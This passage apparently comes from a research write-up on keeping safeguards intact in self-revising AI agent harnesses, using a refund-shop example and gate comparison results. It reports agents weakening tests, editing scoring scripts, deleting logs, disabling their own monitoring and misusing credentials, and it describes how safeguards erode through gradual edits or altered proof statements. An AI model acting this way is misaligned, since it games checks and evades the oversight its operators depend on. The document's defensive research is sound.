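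### Keeping the checks out of reach

The most direct remedy is to put safeguards and evaluators where the agent can't edit them. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that a self-revising harness never control its own permissions, its grading or its audit logs. They cite audits in which agents often weakened tests or edited scoring scripts they could reach, and others in which agents could delete their own logs. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

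Gertler and colleagues warn that a harness can also lose its protection gradually through small edits, which they call "progressive envelope degradation". The refund agent might first relax a test so that it accepts incomplete records, then give a new tool access to the payment service, and later switch off the approval step for that tool. Each edit could have a reasonable explanation, so a reviewer who compared each version only with the one before might accept all three. Comparing the latest version with the original would show that the agent could now pay people without approval. Gertler and colleagues therefore want every significant change recorded in storage where the agent can add entries but can't alter old ones.

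Protected storage doesn't guarantee a complete record, as the missing logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine show. Gertler and colleagues recommend recording each change where it takes effect and comparing the record with independent observations. For the shop, that could mean getting the list of refunds from the payment company instead of the agent's log. The list would include any refunds the agent failed to record, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had opened another customer's order.

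The shop can easily put `allowed` in a separate service that the agent has no permission to change. The agent could then revise its prompt, memory and planner without affecting the refund cap. The written rule about damaged goods is harder to protect, because it has to appear in the prompt alongside text the agent revises.

### Frozen text and tests without each safeguard

A loop can freeze that rule by restoring the original wording after every edit. So and colleagues tried this in four loops where a model freely rewrote the rest of the harness. All four kept their safeguards and solved more harmless tasks than the other freely rewritten harnesses, and Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 1.9% of runs. In the simulated service, they froze only the instruction to ask the owner first. All six loops stayed protected while the gate deleted the other, more burdensome safeguards.

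Freezing the sentences in a harness that matter for safety requires someone to know which ones they are, and it can't stop an agent from contradicting them elsewhere. In one harness, a new tip discouraged extra account checks, which worked against a safeguard that was still there word for word.

Another remedy tests what would happen if a safeguard failed. The gate removes one safeguard at a time from the proposed harness, runs each reduced version on tasks with a trap, and accepts the edit only if every version stays protected. Such a gate would refuse to reduce the harness to VERIFY alone, because removing VERIFY would then expose the harm. The table compares it with other gates in the credential environment, with six loops for each:

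| Gate | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse under Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, with harm check on the batch | 1 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, with 120 runs to check for harm | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Greedy, with each safeguard removed in turn | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Significance test | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Checking the new harness for harm with 120 runs kept every loop safe for DeepSeek but still allowed most of the redundancy to be removed. Removing safeguards one at a time used a similar amount of computing and produced much safer harnesses for the weaker model. The significance test did best here because the safeguards hindered the agent little, so it accepted almost no deletions. It also rejects many good edits, and one that really improved success by 7.5 percentage points would pass only 8% of the time.

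The gate that tests safeguards by removing them in turn reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent solved where safeguards slowed it down. In the simulated service, the gate kept three of the four safeguards, and the agent solved 35 percentage points fewer harmless tasks than it could have. The gate also checks only whole safeguards, so it allowed the model to weaken the wording of VERIFY in all three loops where a model rewrote the text freely.

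### Proofs for each edit

Proving that an edit preserves one property is far more practical than proving that it makes the agent better, which Schmidhuber's machine had to do, as the checks on revised permission policies show. The shop could require every new version of the harness to come with a machine-checked proof that no single refund exceeds 100 dollars. If the agent added a shortcut that paid loyal customers without calling `allowed`, the proof would fail and the gate would reject the edit. If the agent only rewrote its memory system, the old proof might still work with little change.

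The agent could write the new proofs itself, since coding agents are now good at this. A separate checker verifies them, so the shop wouldn't have to trust the agent's reasoning. But the agent must not be able to change the checker or the statement to be proved. Otherwise it could change 100 to 1,000 in the statement and supply a valid proof.

Proof obligations can also fail to preserve redundant checks. Suppose both `allowed` and the payment service enforce the cap. A proof that the whole system respects the cap would still succeed after the agent deleted either check, just as the credential harness still looked safe after losing AUTH. If the shop wants both checks, it needs a separate obligation for each. Losing one is less dangerous here than with written safeguards, because the remaining check doesn't depend on which model the shop uses. The loss would matter if one of the proof's assumptions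 were false, for example if the agent found a way to reach the payment service without going through `allowed`.

Shah and Kathrotia list verifiable guarantees for self-modifying code as an open research problem. Written safeguards like the damaged-goods rule will still depend on keeping their wording fixed and on repeated tests, which the shop must rerun whenever it changes its model. Testing four safeguards would take 120 runs at 30 runs for each safeguard removed, the number that So and colleagues used.
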